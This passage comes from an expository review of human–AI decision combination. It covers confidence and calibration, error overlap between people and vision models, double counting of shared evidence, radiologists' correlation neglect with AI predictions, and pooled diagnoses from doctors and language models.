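| Labels, machine confidence | 92.5 | 89.5 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
| Everything except human confidence | 92.8 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| Everything | 93.3 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 74.8 |

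Machine confidence, human confidence and the error model all help, and they help most on the noisiest images, where using all three adds 11.2 points. Machine confidence has the largest effect, partly because the machine gives a probability for all sixteen labels and the person rates only one. In a regression over all the conditions, machine confidence raised the odds of a correct answer by about 29%, compared with about 11% each for human confidence and the error model.

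A person's confidence rating is easy to collect, but how much it helps depends on what else is available. At the highest noise level, it adds five points when combined with the labels alone, but only one point when the other two ingredients are already included. The row without human confidence uses roughly the same information as the confusion-matrix formula, so asking people how sure they are would probably improve that formula's results only slightly.

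Confidence is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) call how well it does this metacognitive sensitivity. This differs from calibration, because a model that gives 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence never indicates which answers are wrong. Temperature scaling can't fix this, since it doesn't change the order of the scores when each answer has a single confidence score.

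Li and Steyvers derive the accuracy of a router that follows whichever judge is more likely to be right, given their confidence. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. One model is also 80% accurate, but its confidence is higher on a randomly chosen correct answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one only 64% of the time. A second model is 70% accurate, but its confidence is higher on the correct answer 92% of the time. By their formula, a router combining the person with the first model would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 88% for the second. The calculation assumes that the person does equally well on the cases the model gets wrong, so shared errors would reduce both gains.

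On the ImageNet-16H data, predicted and observed team accuracies correlated at 0.92. Teams were more accurate when either the person or the network had greater sensitivity, after accounting for how accurate each was alone. In some cases, a less accurate person with more informative confidence made a better partner for the same network than a more accurate person did.

### Why people and networks fail on different images

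The low latent correlation between people and networks agrees with an earlier and simpler measurement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared right and wrong answers image by image. Their measure, error consistency, starts from the share of images on which two judges are both right or both wrong. It subtracts the share expected by chance and divides by the largest possible excess over chance:

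κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two judges are each right on 80% of images, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of images. If the observed share is 84%, Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard measure of agreement, is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa equals the phi coefficient when the two judges are equally accurate, and is closer to zero than phi otherwise.

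People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among sixteen categories. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.331 between people and only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. κ was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. CORnet-S was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was. If every judge were right 80% of the time, these values would give an oracle accuracy of about 91% for two people, 95% for a person and a network, and 85% for two networks.

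The networks were similar to each other even when their designs differed. More accurate networks did not consistently make more human-like errors. Among sixteen networks, κ increased with ImageNet accuracy for silhouettes, decreased with it for ordinary photographs, and had no clear relation to it for the mixed shape-and-texture images or for line drawings.

Part of the difference comes from how people and networks use shape and texture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that when the two conflict, people follow the shape about 96% of the time, while standard networks tend to follow the texture. A distortion that destroys texture but preserves outlines will therefore reduce a network's accuracy more than a person's.

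The difference remains when networks learn from human labels. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied thirteen networks trained on error-prone human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. People were right on about 82% of images and the networks on between 84.5% and 90%. People's accuracy barely changed with the networks' confidence, and they were more accurate than the networks on the images where the networks were least confident. The networks, however, did worse on images that people found hard.

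Liu and colleagues then paired classifiers after training, without changing the networks. One network alone was right on 84.96% of images. Pairing it with a person who was right on 81.88% gave an oracle accuracy of 95.82%, while pairing it with a second network that was right on 89.95% gave only 92.34%. The person helped more, despite being less accurate than the second network, because the person's errors overlapped less with the first network's. These figures imply a phi of about 0.11 between the person and the first network and 0.57 between the two networks.

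A simple router that used the person's answer whenever the network's confidence fell below about 0.6 reached 90.05% accuracy, capturing nearly half of the possible gain. Adding a person to the most accurate network raised accuracy from 89.95% to 92.66%, while adding the best available second network raised it to 91.14%. Combining the first network with a majority vote of three people, instead of one person, gave 93.15%. The vote alone was 90.97% accurate, so the network added only about two points.

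Combining human labels with a network's may have helped unusually much in this experiment because the people were careless. The workers who labelled similar photographs for CIFAR-10H got only 4.62% wrong, compared with about 18% here. Many of the extra mistakes were probably slips on easy images. A network gets those images right, and a confidence threshold catches the slips. More careful people would make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors would be on images that are hard for everyone.

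### Whether newer vision models err more like people

Newer vision models make errors more like people's, though people's errors still resemble each other more. Wolff and colleagues measured an average κ of 0.28 between people and a large version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The previous record was 0.31, for the image generator Imagen used as a classifier. These averages cover seventeen sets of altered images, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.068 for one set in 2020.

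Blurring the images for CLIP, but not for people, raised the model's κ to 0.37 and halved the remaining gap between its agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. Wolff and colleagues explain that the human eye and early visual processing also filter out fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. Part of the earlier difference may therefore come from how briefly people saw the images, and doctors who examine a scan for several minutes might differ from a model in other ways.

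In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared families of models on images grouped by how hard people found them. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks, the type that Steyvers and colleagues used, were fairly similar to people on mildly distorted images, but on severely distorted ones their agreement with people sometimes fell almost to chance. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

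Xu and colleagues also measured how often two judges chose the same wrong label when both were wrong, which κ and phi do not capture. On mildly distorted images, several models came close to the human level on this measure. Some distortions seem to lead people and models to the same wrong label.

If the latent correlation has risen too, the range of useful partners has narrowed. For a person who is right 80% of the time, raising the correlation from 0.33 to 0.5 rules out networks that are more than 89% accurate. Models have also become more accurate. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models on six new kinds of distortion, chosen to be rare even in training data collected from the web. The best models matched or outperformed the best of nineteen human observers.

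High accuracy makes κ harder to interpret, because unequal error rates limit κ as they limit phi. If a person is wrong on 20% of images and a model on only 2%, κ can't exceed 0.15, even if the person misses every image that the model gets wrong. A low κ for a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that a person could correct its errors. In this example, a router could improve on the model's accuracy by at most two percentage points.

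There is less evidence outside object recognition on whether models make errors like people's. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people's and models' errors on six tests of reading charts and graphs. Every model's errors were far less consistent with people's than people's errors were with each other's. GPT-4V usually came closest, though newer models have since overtaken it. For descriptions of scenes, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that only one type of error remained significant in multimodal language models. The paper suggests that these models sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do.

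## When the person and the model rely on the same evidence

When a person and a network judge the same photograph, they share at least some of their evidence, even if they use different parts of it. The confusion-matrix formula does not account for this overlap. People who see a model's prediction before they decide can also fail to account for it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the evidence in a case makes label A 80% likely and label B 20% likely. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.8. A person reads the same evidence and always names the likelier label, so in cases of this kind they are right 80% of the time, whichever label is true. The formula multiplies the model's odds for A, 4 to 1, by another 4 for the person's label, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. The correct figure is still 80%, because anyone who had seen the model's output could have predicted the person's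 answer. Two more people who read the evidence the same way would raise the formula's odds to 256 to 1, or 99.6%.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates the mistake of double-counting evidence with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker evidence than two independent reports. Most person-model pairs are probably in this middle range.

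In the 80% example, the combined answer is still A, and only the confidence is wrong. That error matters when someone acts only above a certain confidence, such as a surgeon who would operate at 90% but not at 80%.

Double counting can also make the answers worse. Suppose the model from the earlier examples, which is right on 95% of the clear half of cases and 65% of the unclear half, is paired with a less consistent person. This person sees the same evidence but answers at random in proportion to it, so when the evidence makes A 65% likely, they say "A" 65% of the time. They are right on 90.5% of the clear cases and 54.5% of the unclear ones, or 72.5% overall. The confusion matrix records only the overall figure, so the combined answer follows the person whenever the model's confidence is below 0.725. This lowers accuracy on the unclear cases from 65% to 54.5%. The team is right on about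 75% of all cases, compared with 80% for the model alone.

An overconfident model would do better in this example. At T = 0.5, its confidence on the unclear cases rises from 0.65 to 0.78, so its prediction overrides the person's label every time and the team scores 80%. A calibrated model's probability already gives the evidence its proper weight, but the formula then counts some of it again through the person's label.

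### Whose calibration the formula preserves

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, analyse the general form of this problem. They model a calibrated judge as sorting cases into groups and giving each case a probability equal to the outcome's true frequency in its group. A judge who puts all cases into one group always gives the base rate, but is still calibrated. The finest possible grouping gives the best possible predictor, whose probability for each case is correct given all the observable evidence. The person also sorts cases into groups, but gives only a label, drawn at random according to their probabilities.

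If the two groupings are independent once the true label is known, the formula's probabilities stay correct within each of the model's groups but not within each of the person's. For example, a doctor might be 95% sure of half her diagnoses and 65% sure of the rest, and be right at those rates. If she reports only the diagnosis and not her confidence, and the model's prediction adds no information, the combined probability is 80% for every patient, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

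A better formula would not solve this, because the single label leaves out the doctor's confidence. In a simulation, Nalisnick and colleagues used the best possible combination of one label and the model's output. The combination was perfectly calibrated within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, its probabilities were off by an average of 9 percentage points when the person's and the model's information overlapped, and 14 when it was independent.

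Without the doctor's confidence, the combined probability is less specific, but 80% is still right on average. Double counting is worse because it makes the probabilities too extreme even on average. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that double counting becomes more likely as the model improves, since a finer grouping is more likely to overlap with the person's. They prove that once the model predicts as well as the shared evidence allows, combining it with any informative person who has no other evidence makes its probabilities wrong, as happened to the 80% accurate model above.

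Their analysis predicts that the best-calibrated model will not give the best combination if the person and the model share their evidence, but will if they have separate evidence.

To test the first half, they used ImageNet-16H again, at the lowest noise level. They varied the temperature of VGG-19 and combined each version with one human label per image, drawn at random from about six. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination, whether they measured accuracy, calibration or log loss (which penalises confident mistakes heavily). They found the same on CIFAR-10H after making the human labels noisier.

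This is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which the calibrated temperature did better than very high or very low ones, since the best temperature can lie between the extremes without being the calibrated one. But on its own it is weak evidence of double counting, because when many temperatures are compared, the one that performs best will often differ from the best-calibrated one by chance.

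The second test is more informative because it varied what the person could see. It used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs that also records each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The model received only the photographs, and the researchers used other classifiers to simulate the people. When the simulated person received only the patient data, the best-calibrated version of the model gave the best combination on all three measures. When the simulated person was the same network as the model, the worst-calibrated version gave the highest accuracy, and the fifth-best-calibrated version gave the best calibration and log loss. When the simulated person received both the photograph and the patient data, the third-best-calibrated version did best.

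The researchers then corrupted the simulated labels in seven ways, using random errors or a bias towards one diagnosis. The prediction held in 55 of the 56 comparisons, which covered the seven corruptions, four simulated people and two measures. The exception was a weak image classifier with 30% random errors, perhaps because it had too little information left to be counted twice.

The simulated people who looked at the photographs probably shared more errors with the model than a dermatologist would, because networks tend to resemble each other more than they resemble people. So the test supports the explanation but doesn't show how much double counting would reduce accuracy in a clinic. On ImageNet-16H, the loss was clearly smaller than the gain from combining, since the formula still outperformed both judges.

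### Learning how the two judges behave together

To avoid double counting, we can drop the assumption of conditional independence and estimate how likely the person's answer is given both the true label and the model's output. If the person always names the label that the model favours, this probability is 1 whichever label is true, so it cancels out and the combined probability stays at 80%. The inconsistent person says "A" 65% of the time on unclear cases that favour A, whether the truth is A or B, so their answer doesn't change the combined probability either.

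One way to estimate this probability is to keep a separate confusion matrix for each combination of the model's top label and a band of confidence. With two labels and two bands, this takes four small matrices. With sixteen labels, it takes 32 matrices of 256 entries each, or more than 8,000 numbers, most of them for mistakes that hardly ever happen. The logistic regression that outperformed the formula on ImageNet-16H is an approximation with fewer numbers to estimate, though it needed several hundred labelled examples. Both approaches also need cases that the person and the model have each judged, whereas the formula's confusion matrix and temperature can be estimated from separate sets of cases.

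*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that calibration can't replace this joint record. If every judge gives a calibrated probability on yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into an answer, the rule will be less accurate than the worst judge in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

The following example uses the construction in their proof. The table lists 32 cases. In another 32, the person and the model swap places.

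| Number of cases | Person's probability of "yes" | Model's probability of "yes" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Yes |

Both judges are calibrated. The person gives 90% to 30 of these cases, and the answer is "yes" in 27 of them. The model gives 40% to 5, and the answer is "yes" in 2. Over all 64 cases, each judge makes five errors. Averaging the probabilities, multiplying the odds and following the more confident judge all give "yes" every time and so make six errors. With a record of both judges' past answers, we would notice that the answer is always "no" when one gives 90% and the other 40%, and make no errors.

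The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated judge is completely certain, it's always safe to follow them, so one judge can make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a judge who is right in 95% of such cases overall may be right less often when the other judge disagrees.

Peng and colleagues prove what can happen in the worst case, but not how often it occurs. The gains on noisy photographs show that simple rules can work well. The result also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. If we score probabilities by their squared error instead, the plain average is never worse than the worst judge. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two labels. They attribute the success of other combination methods either to independent predictions or to having learned how the judges behave together. Nobody can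 guarantee that a person's and a model's predictions will be independent, so the remaining option is to learn how the two behave together.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting several human labels per case. Unlike a single label, repeated answers show how sure the person is, so with enough of them the person's calibration can be recovered. But people remember what they said, so a second answer to the same photograph may only repeat the first. More labels also don't prevent double counting, and they make it worse if each one enters the formula as independent evidence, as the 99.6% in the first example shows.

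### Calibrating the model to the person's confidence

Another remedy is to adjust the model's probabilities to the person's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) propose this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for people who see a model's probability and then make the decision themselves. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as the model's confidence or their own increases, and prove that this behavior can prevent the best decisions even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

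The table gives an example with four equally large groups of patients. Each entry is the share of that group's patients who would benefit from a treatment.

| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor less confident | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor more confident | 70% | 40% |

The model is calibrated, because the columns average 40% and 60%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because the rows average 45% and 55%. The best policy is to treat the groups at 70% and 80%, which is the right decision for 75% of patients. But under this policy, when the doctor is more confident, they treat patients the model puts at 40% and not those it puts at 60%. A doctor who is never less willing to treat when the model's number is higher can be right for at most 70% of patients.

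The solution is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The model would then show 10% or 80% when the doctor is less confident, and 70% or 40% when the doctor is more confident, so the doctor can treat every patient for whom the model shows more than 50%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that, with this calibration, there is always a close-to-optimal policy that is more likely to treat as the doctor's or the model's confidence rises, and that the remaining loss shrinks with the calibration error.

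This also requires joint data. The number of cases needed grows with the number of confidence levels, and it roughly quadruples when the permitted error is halved. The doctor has to state their confidence before seeing the model's number, which already combines the two judgements. A doctor who weighs that number against their own confidence again will count their confidence twice. People still have to find a good policy, because the theorem only guarantees that one exists.

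Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in 15,063 predictions by 471 American participants, who recorded their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's confidence. The participants judged which period a painting came from, whether a comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, and whether someone earned more than $50,000. As the theory assumes, the higher the classifier's confidence, the more they raised their own. They did better with the classifier than without it on all four tasks, but they outperformed the classifier only on the city task, where its confidence was best aligned with theirs.

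Four tasks are too few to show that alignment made the difference, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution because they did not vary alignment within any task. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) varied it in a game in which people guessed whether a card was red. The researchers gave different groups AI confidence that was more or less aligned with the players' own, and used multicalibration to improve the alignment. They found that alignment affected how much the players gained from the AI.

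### A person who ignores the overlap

People who decide after seeing a model's prediction need some idea of how much it overlaps with what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, the probability after both flags is still 6.5%. Treating such agreement as independent confirmation is a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

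Amin and colleagues calculate how much this mistake worsens a numerical judgement. They describe each source of information by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance. The person's belief before seeing any evidence has precision τ0, their own signal has precision τH and the AI's signal has precision τA. The person weights each source by its precision, which would be best if the errors were independent.

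The overlap λ is the covariance between the two signals' errors, divided by the variance of the person's error. If both signals are averages of many equally informative clues, λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The share of the person's clues that the AI has can be quite different if one of them has many more clues than the other.

Write T for the sum of the three precisions. The expected squared error of the person's final estimate is

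1/T + 2λτA/T².

The first term is the error the person expects to make, and the error they would make if the signals were independent. The second term, 2λτA/T², comes from the overlap. It is twice the product of the weights on the two signals, τH/T and τA/T, and the covariance of their errors, λ/τH.

Suppose the prior has precision 1 and both signals have precision 2. The person or the AI alone then has an expected squared error of 1/3. When their signals are combined, T is 5, so the error is 0.2 + 0.16λ, which exceeds 1/3 once λ is above about 0.83. Because the signals are equally precise, λ here equals the correlation between their errors. The last column of the table shows what a person who knew the overlap could achieve.

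| Overlap λ | Error the person expects | Error when ignoring overlap | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.273 |
| 0.83 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.314 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.333 |

At λ = 0.5, ignoring the overlap adds only 0.007 to the estimate's error. It affects the person's confidence much more, since they expect an error of 0.200 and get 0.280. At high overlap, the estimate gets worse because the person moves too far from their prior belief. Without a prior, ignoring the overlap between two equally precise signals would not harm the estimate, since their best weights are equal anyway.

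An imprecise AI can do more harm. Amin and colleagues show that if λ is below one half, even a very imprecise AI helps someone who ignores the overlap. If λ is above one half, the AI helps that person only if its precision exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1). In the example, with λ = 0.7, an AI with precision below 1.2 makes the person's decisions worse. Between 1.2 and about 2.3, the person with the AI does better than either alone, and above about 2.3, the AI alone does better than the person with the AI. With the best weights, seeing the AI's signal would never hurt, and the person with a more precise AI would still do better than that AI alone.

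Amin and colleagues conclude that if people keep ignoring the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, the AI will eventually improve enough to do better alone than combined with a person. This assumes that the AI keeps gaining new clues until then. If only the person has access to some clues, such as how a patient looks and moves, the AI's precision may stop rising before it reaches that threshold.

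### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals make this mistake. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and in some conditions they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. For each possible finding, they stated a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, had access only to the X-ray.

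Many of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. It gave a randomly chosen positive case a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided report raised this to 88%.

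The radiologists did not achieve this gain themselves. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their answers were no closer to the experts'. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average deviation from the experts by 4%. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. A person who combined the information correctly would not do worse on average with the AI, even when its prediction was uncertain.

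To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with and without the AI for the same patients. Some radiologists read each case again after at least two weeks, while others read every case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers fitted a model in which the final log odds are

b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (the radiologist's own log odds).

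Someone who combines the two correctly has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's prediction that adds to their own reading. Someone who neglects the correlation counts the whole prediction as new evidence. The researchers fitted one version of the model with this neglect and two without it. The version with neglect fitted much better, with a misfit of 3.25 compared to 32.22 and 29.27 for the others.

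In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. So the radiologists treated the AI's information as independent of their own, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent information deserves. These errors partly offset each other. In the 80% example at the start, someone with these weights would arrive at 83% instead of 94%.

Underweighting the AI's prediction doesn't help when the person updates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates the probability at 50%, while the AI estimates 30%. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, it counts in favour of the finding because 30% is well above the base rate, and it raises the radiologist's estimate from 50% to 79%. Even with a weight of 0.26, it raises the estimate to 59%. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same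 shadow, so it is probably a reason to go below 50%.

The radiologists' answers show this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, while the model of correct updating predicts lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by whether the AI should help or harm radiologists who neglect the correlation. The average deviation from the experts fell by 0.095 in the cases where the AI should help and rose by 0.042 in the cases where it should harm. Correct updating would have reduced the deviation in the second group by 0.085.

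A radiologist who worries about being sued might raise their probability after a warning but never lower it. This would also explain why uncertain predictions did harm, but not why radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, because in those cases they lowered their probabilities.

The evidence for correlation neglect is good but indirect. The researchers can't observe what a radiologist saw in an X-ray, so they infer it from the probabilities the radiologist reported without the AI. If those reports leave out something the radiologist saw and the AI also used, the estimate of what the AI adds will be wrong. The researchers also didn't preregister this part of the analysis. The lack of an average benefit comes directly from the experiment and doesn't depend on the model of how radiologists update.

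Correlation neglect may not be the main problem in other jobs. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, describes a separate experiment with fact-checkers. When the AI was very confident, fact-checkers who saw its predictions did worse than the AI alone, mostly because they overestimated the value of their own information. Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities better, or training the AI to focus on information that people don't already use.

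Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If the radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

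## Pooling the diagnoses of doctors and language models

One way to get the gain that the radiologists missed is to collect the doctor's and the model's answers separately and combine them with a rule. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models and open-ended diagnoses, which are not chosen from a short list of labels.

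### Written cases and free-text answers

The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors post and solve cases. Each case is a vignette, a short description of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. In one, a 40-year-old woman has a cough, a fever, shortness of breath and chest pain that has worsened over two weeks. She is wheezing, her X-ray is normal, and her social history includes recent construction in Ohio. Each case's writer supplies the correct diagnosis, and a board of medical professionals checks it before anyone tries to solve the case.

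About 1,400 senior doctors and 2,300 doctors in training gave 40,762 answers to 2,133 case vignettes. An answer could be one diagnosis or a ranked list of diagnoses (a differential diagnosis). The researchers gave the same vignettes to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, and asked each model to rank its five most probable diagnoses.

The answers were free text, so the same disease could appear under many names. The researchers matched every answer to SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary of more than 360,000 concepts, each with a code and a list of synonyms. Their program first standardised spelling and word forms, then looked for a concept or synonym with exactly the same words. This matched 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a model trained on medical text picked the concept closest in meaning.

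When the researchers tried this second method on answers that already had an exact match, it chose the same concept 99.4% of the time. Those answers were easy to match, so the method is probably less reliable on the unusual phrases it was needed for. A wrong match can make a correct diagnosis count as an error. Such errors depend partly on wording, so they could make the physicians' and the models' mistakes look less correlated than they are.

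### Ranks, weights and a small pool

The pooling rule gives each diagnosis a score. A diagnosis at rank r on someone's list earns 1/r points, multiplied by that person's or model's weight w. Adding up the points from all the lists gives

score of a diagnosis = w1/r1 + w2/r2 + …,

where a list that omits the diagnosis contributes nothing. The diagnoses with the highest scores form the group's ranked list.

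The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the rest. Every member of a group started with a weight of 1. After each training case, each member who was right gained weight equal to the share of the group that was wrong. In a pair, a member gained 0.5 for each case that only they got right, and nothing when both were right. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases.

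Suppose that in training the model alone was right on 90 cases and the physician alone on 60. Their weights are then 46 and 31. For a new patient, they give the following (invented) lists.

| Diagnosis | Model's rank | Physician's rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histoplasmosis | 2 | 1 | 23 + 31 = 54 |
| Pneumonia | 1 | not listed | 46 |
| Bronchitis | not listed | 2 | 15.5 |
| Asthma | 3 | not listed | 15.3 |

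The pool ranks histoplasmosis, a fungal lung infection, first, even though the model has more weight and ranked pneumonia first. A weighted vote between two single labels would always choose the one with more weight. The ranked list shows which other diagnoses the model rated as likely, so it partly replaces the confidence used in the earlier methods.

With these weights, the physician can overturn the model's first choice only in favour of a diagnosis that the model ranked second or third. If the model left out histoplasmosis, that diagnosis would score 31 and come second to pneumonia. If two physicians both ranked it first, it would score 62 and win without any support from the model.

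### Accuracy of the groups

An average physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases. Pooling the diagnoses of five physicians raised this to 78%. The table gives the models' results, in per cent, from the study's preprint, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024).

| Model or group | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top five |
|---|---|---|
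| Llama 2 70B | 23.1 | 44.8 |
| Mistral Large | 38.7 | 57.1 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 40.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 | 44.4 | 62.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.7 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 | 48.7 | 69.8 |
| All five models | 48.2 | 71.8 |

Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the group of five models outperformed 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians had solved. But five pooled physicians listed the correct diagnosis more often than five pooled models. Part of the pooled physicians' advantage over a single physician may come from having longer lists. A physician could stop after one diagnosis, while the models were asked for five, so pooling physicians fills places that one of them left empty. List length doesn't affect how often the correct diagnosis comes first.

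Groups that mixed physicians and models were the most accurate. A physician and a model together did better than either alone, and adding a model to a group of physicians helped at nearly every group size. Even Llama 2, which was worse than the average physician, usually helped a little. Adding one physician improved every model and the group of five models, with the largest gain for the weakest model and the smallest for the strongest. The results were similar in the five most common medical specialties. Groups of medical students and models outperformed single physicians and even some groups of physicians.

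### How far the errors overlapped

The Max Planck Society's announcement of the study, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, attributes the result to doctors and language models making systematically different errors that cancel each other out. Zöller and colleagues measured this by examining cases where one judge failed to list the correct diagnosis.

The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually first. When the physician missed it, a model listed it 31% to 51% of the time.

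The errors still overlapped considerably. These figures imply that the best model and a physician both missed the correct diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been unrelated. The correlation between their errors (phi) is about 0.3, and it is almost the same for the weakest model. At least one of the two lists, the best model's or the physician's, contained the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases. The pooled list cannot contain it more often than that, because it includes only diagnoses from those two lists.

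A model can add less to a group of five physicians than to a single physician. The group missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases. The models got 17% to 32% of those cases right, so even the best model could correct the group in only about 7% of all cases. The phi between the group's errors and the best model's is about 0.4, higher than for a single physician. Pooling removes many individual mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining errors are on cases that are hard for everyone.

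Phi also ignores which wrong answers the judges gave, and this matters a great deal here. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first. Two models did so more often. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, unrelated mistakes are spread across the list, while correct answers share the same code and add up.

### Different errors or just more judges

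Adding almost any competent judges would have produced much of the improvement. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*, an earlier test on 200 vignettes, Barabucci, Shia and colleagues (2024) found an average accuracy of 59.0% for single models and 75.3% for groups of three, with no human involved. Groups of five physicians, with no model involved, scored 27 percentage points higher than single physicians.

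Zöller and colleagues compared groups of physicians with groups of the same size in which a model replaced one physician. Replacing a physician with either of the two best models improved the group's diagnoses. This comparison controls for group size but not for ability, because those models were also better at diagnosis than the physician they replaced.

Adding GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, the best model, did not increase how often the correct diagnosis came first, and no combination of models put it first more than 48.8% of the time. Adding a physician did help, even though the average physician was less accurate than GPT-4. Neither the physician's ability nor the number of judges can explain this, so it must be that physicians' answers differ from Claude's in more useful ways than GPT-4's do.

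The pooling rule suggests that this gain came from physicians moving the model's second or third choice into first place. Claude 3 Opus had the correct diagnosis in one of those two places in 13% of cases. If the model has the larger weight, a single physician can add a diagnosis that the model missed entirely to the list, but cannot move it into first place. A second model is less useful than a physician for moving the correct diagnosis up because it is more likely to share Claude's wrong first choice.

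### From vignettes to patients

All of these gains were measured on written cases that an editorial board selected partly for their teaching value. Zöller and colleagues think the selection may have left out very hard or rare cases, as well as many of the simple ones common in ordinary clinics. Physicians made more errors on the vignettes than studies of outpatient and emergency care usually report, so a second judge had more errors to correct. The researchers therefore regard their improvement as an upper bound on what clinics could expect. The physicians and models also worked from the same finished summary, whereas a doctor seeing a patient decides what to ask and notices things that nobody writes down. This difference could make the human answer either more or less valuable in a clinic than it was on the vignettes.

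The pool also relied on answers that the physicians and models had given separately, which is hard to maintain once they work together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a version of GPT each assessed a case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% with ordinary reference materials. The AI alone scored 90%. The differences between the AI and the teams were not statistically significant, but the trial provides no evidence that the clinicians improved on the AI's performance.

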